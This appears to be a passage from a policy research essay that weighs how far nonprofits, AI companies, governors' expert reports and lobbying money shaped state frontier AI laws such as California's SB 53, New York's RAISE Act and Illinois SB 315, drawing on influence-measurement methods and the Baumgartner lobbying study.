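Researchers can also ask participants and observers who mattered. This is easy to do and can cover every kind of influence, from private meetings to election spending, but it measures a group's reputation for influence. Groups may exaggerate their role to please members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. Dür reports that in European trade policy, nonprofits complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the nonprofits. In AI politics, David Sacks has similarly complained about the safety groups, and Brendan Steinhauser about the industry's money. Outside experts may just repeat common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

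The remaining method, which Dür calls preference attainment, compares the decision with what each side wanted. It can pick up secret influence, because whatever happened in private should still show in the result. One version, from a study of 15 European Commission proposals, subtracts two distances:

influence = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final decision|

Suppose a draft law gives companies 30 days to report an incident, a group wants 5 days, and the final law says 15. The gap between the text and the group's position falls from 25 days to 10, so the group scores 15. But anyone else who wanted a deadline of 15 days or less also scores 15, including people who never contacted the legislature. Comparing texts therefore tends to overstate influence. Dür suggests combining it with process tracing, which tends to understate influence, though he admits that researchers may not know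 what to do when the results conflict.

### Scoring SB 53

In a press release of 9 July 2025, Encode applauded the amendments that turned SB 53 into a frontier AI bill. That version, plus the audits a committee added a week later, roughly represents the sponsors' position. The opponents' position comes from the trade coalition's letters and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's list of changes made for opponents.

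| Provision | Sponsors' side | Opponents' side | Signed law | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company size | Heavier duties for larger companies | Duties that don't depend on size | Size test kept, at a higher threshold | Sponsors |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Extra time to investigate first | Within 15 days | Sponsors |
| Violations | Penalties without a grace period | 60 days to correct them first | No grace period | Sponsors |
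| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | None | Opponents |
| Changes to which companies the law covers | Attorney General can make them | Attorney General can't | Only the legislature can | Opponents |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Employees only | Opponents |

The provisions in the table split evenly, three for each side, but that count depends on which provisions are included. The maximum fine and the level of detail in safety frameworks also moved toward what the opponents wanted, and adding them makes the count 5–3 in the opponents' favor.

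The starting point for the comparison matters as much. Almost everything in the signed law was a gain for the sponsors if the comparison starts in early 2025, when the bill contained only whistleblower protection and CalCompute, but they mostly lost ground if it starts in July.

A simple count also gives all six rows equal weight, although outside audits would have changed companies' behaviour far more than the lack of a grace period does. The sponsors' priorities also differed. Economic Security California Action, which put access to computing power first, did well by its own standard even without audits.

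The sponsors' score would also fall sharply if it were measured against what they sought in SB 1047, since SB 53 left out most of that bill's stricter rules. By 2025 the sponsors were asking for less, so they got a larger share of what they asked for. Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as writing into law the voluntary commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A group could score 100% without influencing the bill at all, by endorsing the final text the night before the vote. But a sponsor that deliberately asks for too much, so that it has something to give up, will get a low score even if its plan works.

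The opponents' half of the table is just as uncertain. In CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Encode says the governor's office helped shape the final amendments, so the opponents may have won those three rows partly because Newsom agreed with them. CalMatters also lists OpenAI as an opponent, but the committee doesn't and the company denies it, so even which side a group was on can be disputed. The sponsors may also have prevented deeper cuts that never appeared in any draft. If both sides lobbied hard and cancelled each other out, the result would look like a tie even though both had a lot of influence.

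### What else could explain the state laws?

A bill needs a committed legislator to carry it through months of opposition. But Wiener carried both SB 1047 and SB 53, so his commitment can't by itself explain why Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. Neither can the support of Encode and Economic Security California Action, which sponsored both bills.

In between, the bill's content and the evidence in front of the governor changed. Newsom's expert group published its final report in June 2025. Within weeks, Wiener had rewritten SB 53, and Encode was describing the new text as the experts' recommendations turned into law. For California, the timing supports the expert group's influence more than any other single explanation. It doesn't show that the report changed Newsom's mind, since he had chosen the group's leaders and may have wanted a reason to sign something. The report also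 endorsed no particular bill, so someone had to turn it into one that could pass. The sponsors may have mattered most at that step, though the public record doesn't show that they did.

In New York, by contrast, the California report can't explain the legislature's vote for the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the month the report came out, and it still resembled SB 1047. The bill's two sponsors therefore deserve more of the credit. California influenced the bill only in December, during the negotiations with Governor Hochul.

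Anthropic was the first large AI company to back California's SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. It endorsed the bill in September 2025, after the largest cuts, so its support can't explain why Wiener rewrote the bill in July, though it may have made the bill easier to sign. In Illinois, both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for SB 315 before it passed, so company support is a much stronger explanation there.

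Public concern about AI was already high before SB 53, according to the survey in Encode's court brief. Steady concern helps explain why few legislators voted against these bills, but not why a governor changed course within a year. It also explains little about details such as the penalty or the reporting deadline.

AI incidents are the explanation that fits the timing worst. The attack on Hugging Face became public after all three governors had signed. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos may have helped in Illinois, since it came a month before the rewrite there. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the AI model Fable 5 opened "a brief window of attention" among policymakers, but they still worry about the wrong risks. An alarming new model may get legislators to act, but they still need someone to offer them a bill.

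### Does money decide who wins?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the largest study of the question. Earlier research had often picked famous fights, where lobbying was most visible. To avoid this, the researchers drew lobbying organisations from federal disclosure reports, giving the most active ones a higher chance of selection. They asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

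The study grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a side, whether or not they worked together, and compared the sides' resources. The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got the outcome it wanted.

| Resource | Side with more of it won | Number of issues |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-level allies in government | 56% | 55 |
| Recent government officials working as lobbyists | 55% | 40 |
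| Members | 53% | 64 |
| Lobbying spending | 52% | 64 |
| Campaign contributions | 47% | 64 |
| High-level allies in government | 45% | 31 |

None of these results is statistically different from a coin toss. In another test, sides with more mid-level allies, such as committee leaders, did slightly better, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbying works through friendly legislators. Baumgartner and colleagues conclude that, overall, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

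Changing existing policy was much harder. After two years, policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues, and after four years it was still the same on six in ten. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

The researchers don't conclude that money is useless. Rich groups often faced other rich groups, and a strong push for change tended to bring out strong opponents. Sides also mixed rich and poor groups. On AIDS drugs for Africa, the activist group ACT UP, which had no lobbyists and said it had no paid staff, opposed one of Washington's most powerful trade associations. The gap between them shrank once the researchers counted each group's allies. Existing policy also reflects earlier victories. "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it," Baumgartner says of wealthy interests in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*.

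Money also mattered more when the sides were badly unequal. Defenders of existing policy had a large advantage on seven issues and won six of them. Those who wanted change had a large advantage on 12 issues and got some change on five. So a big budget seems to help more in blocking a law than in passing one.

Other research suggests that money plays an indirect role. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013) describes a survey of nearly 800 lobbyists, covering 77 issues. Money alone didn't make an organisation more successful, but richer organisations used certain tactics more, and some of those tactics were associated with success. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides can cancel out while a small top tier of groups still tends to get what it wants.

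### Does this fit AI law?

The status quo held in the fight over the federal moratorium, where small groups and their allies successfully defended existing state laws. It has also held in most of the country, since most states still have no frontier AI law. Looking only at California, New York and Illinois makes change seem easier than it is.

Unions, children's groups and Anthropic also supported SB 53, so comparing only Encode's budget with Meta's leaves them out. Comparing each side's total resources, as Baumgartner and colleagues do, would make the industry's advantage smaller, though probably still large. A large advantage matters here because it seems to help most in defending the status quo, as opponents of new rules do.

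The 2009 study is a weaker guide to elections. It covered federal issues before super PACs existed, so it included nothing like the campaign against Alex Bores. A study of active issues would also miss any bills that such campaigns deter legislators from introducing. The terms of debate changed on only four of the study's 98 issues, but most of the 98 were old disputes. Frontier AI law is new, and whoever first defines the problem may have more influence than lobbyists usually do.

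### Keeping strong options off the agenda

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) studied industry influence on AI policy through 17 interviews in early 2024 with government staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They define regulatory capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes harmful laws that companies didn't influence, as well as lobbying that fails.

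Interviewees named agenda-setting as a route for industry influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Most worried that influence would leave rules too weak or prevent them altogether, while only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Most interviewees didn't think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

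Some of the interviewees' concerns apply closely to SB 53, which came a year later. They worried that voluntary company policies, such as Anthropic's, would set the agenda for regulation. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because this costs them little and forces competitors to match them. Both sides in the scoring table argued over safety frameworks, which companies had introduced, and the score can't show who chose that design. A kinder explanation is that legislators copied the only working examples they had and made them binding.

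SB 53 never included a ban on releasing dangerous models, so no vote or amendment shows when the idea was dropped. Dür describes something similar in European farm policy, where officials are likely to anticipate the farm lobby's reaction before they propose reforms. Wiener already knew Newsom's objections to SB 1047 from the veto message. Companies had fought that bill, so they may share responsibility for the missing ban, but Newsom had objections of his own. Comparing successive bills is one of the few ways to find options that were dropped like this. New York's legislature passed a release ban in 2025 and negotiations with Hochul removed it, so the idea was politically possible until then.

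The interviews rely on people's judgments of who had influence, a common weakness of this method. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of possible mechanisms, and no interviewee worked for a company that develops these models. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used published articles instead. It sorted industry tactics into 27 patterns and found 249 examples in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. The examples show that the tactics are widespread, but not how often they changed a law, and the sample doesn't cover the American state bills.

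Judging companies and nonprofits by the same standard would help. Tran and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule that matches one group's preferences doesn't by itself prove capture. Likewise, a law that matches Encode's preferences doesn't by itself prove that Encode influenced it.

### Have nonprofits become isolated?

Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that civil society has lost influence since late 2022. They say governments and companies first agreed with nonprofits that AI needed guardrails, then withdrew as company lobbying grew, leaving advocates "isolated" and much weaker. They add that corporate funders cut back in 2025, that foundations face pressure from the Trump administration, and that nonprofits may no longer have the expertise to take part in technical decisions. Google's charitable arm paid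 for the report, but the report criticises a Google product, so it doesn't read like a defence of the company.

The report's main example from California is the veto of SB 1047. But Newsom signed SB 53 shortly before the researchers stopped updating the report in October 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Encode has grown since then, and it takes no corporate money, so cuts by companies wouldn't have affected it directly. The argument about isolation fits groups that depend on companies or government grants better than it fits frontier AI groups, which have their own donors.

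The point about technical standards is stronger. In April 2025 Google released A2A, a protocol that lets AI agents from different companies work together, without taking it through an open standards body. Most of the experts who raised concerns about security and privacy came from the AI industry rather than from nonprofits. About 150 organisations adopted the protocol anyway, and there was no bill for a small group to sponsor or amend.
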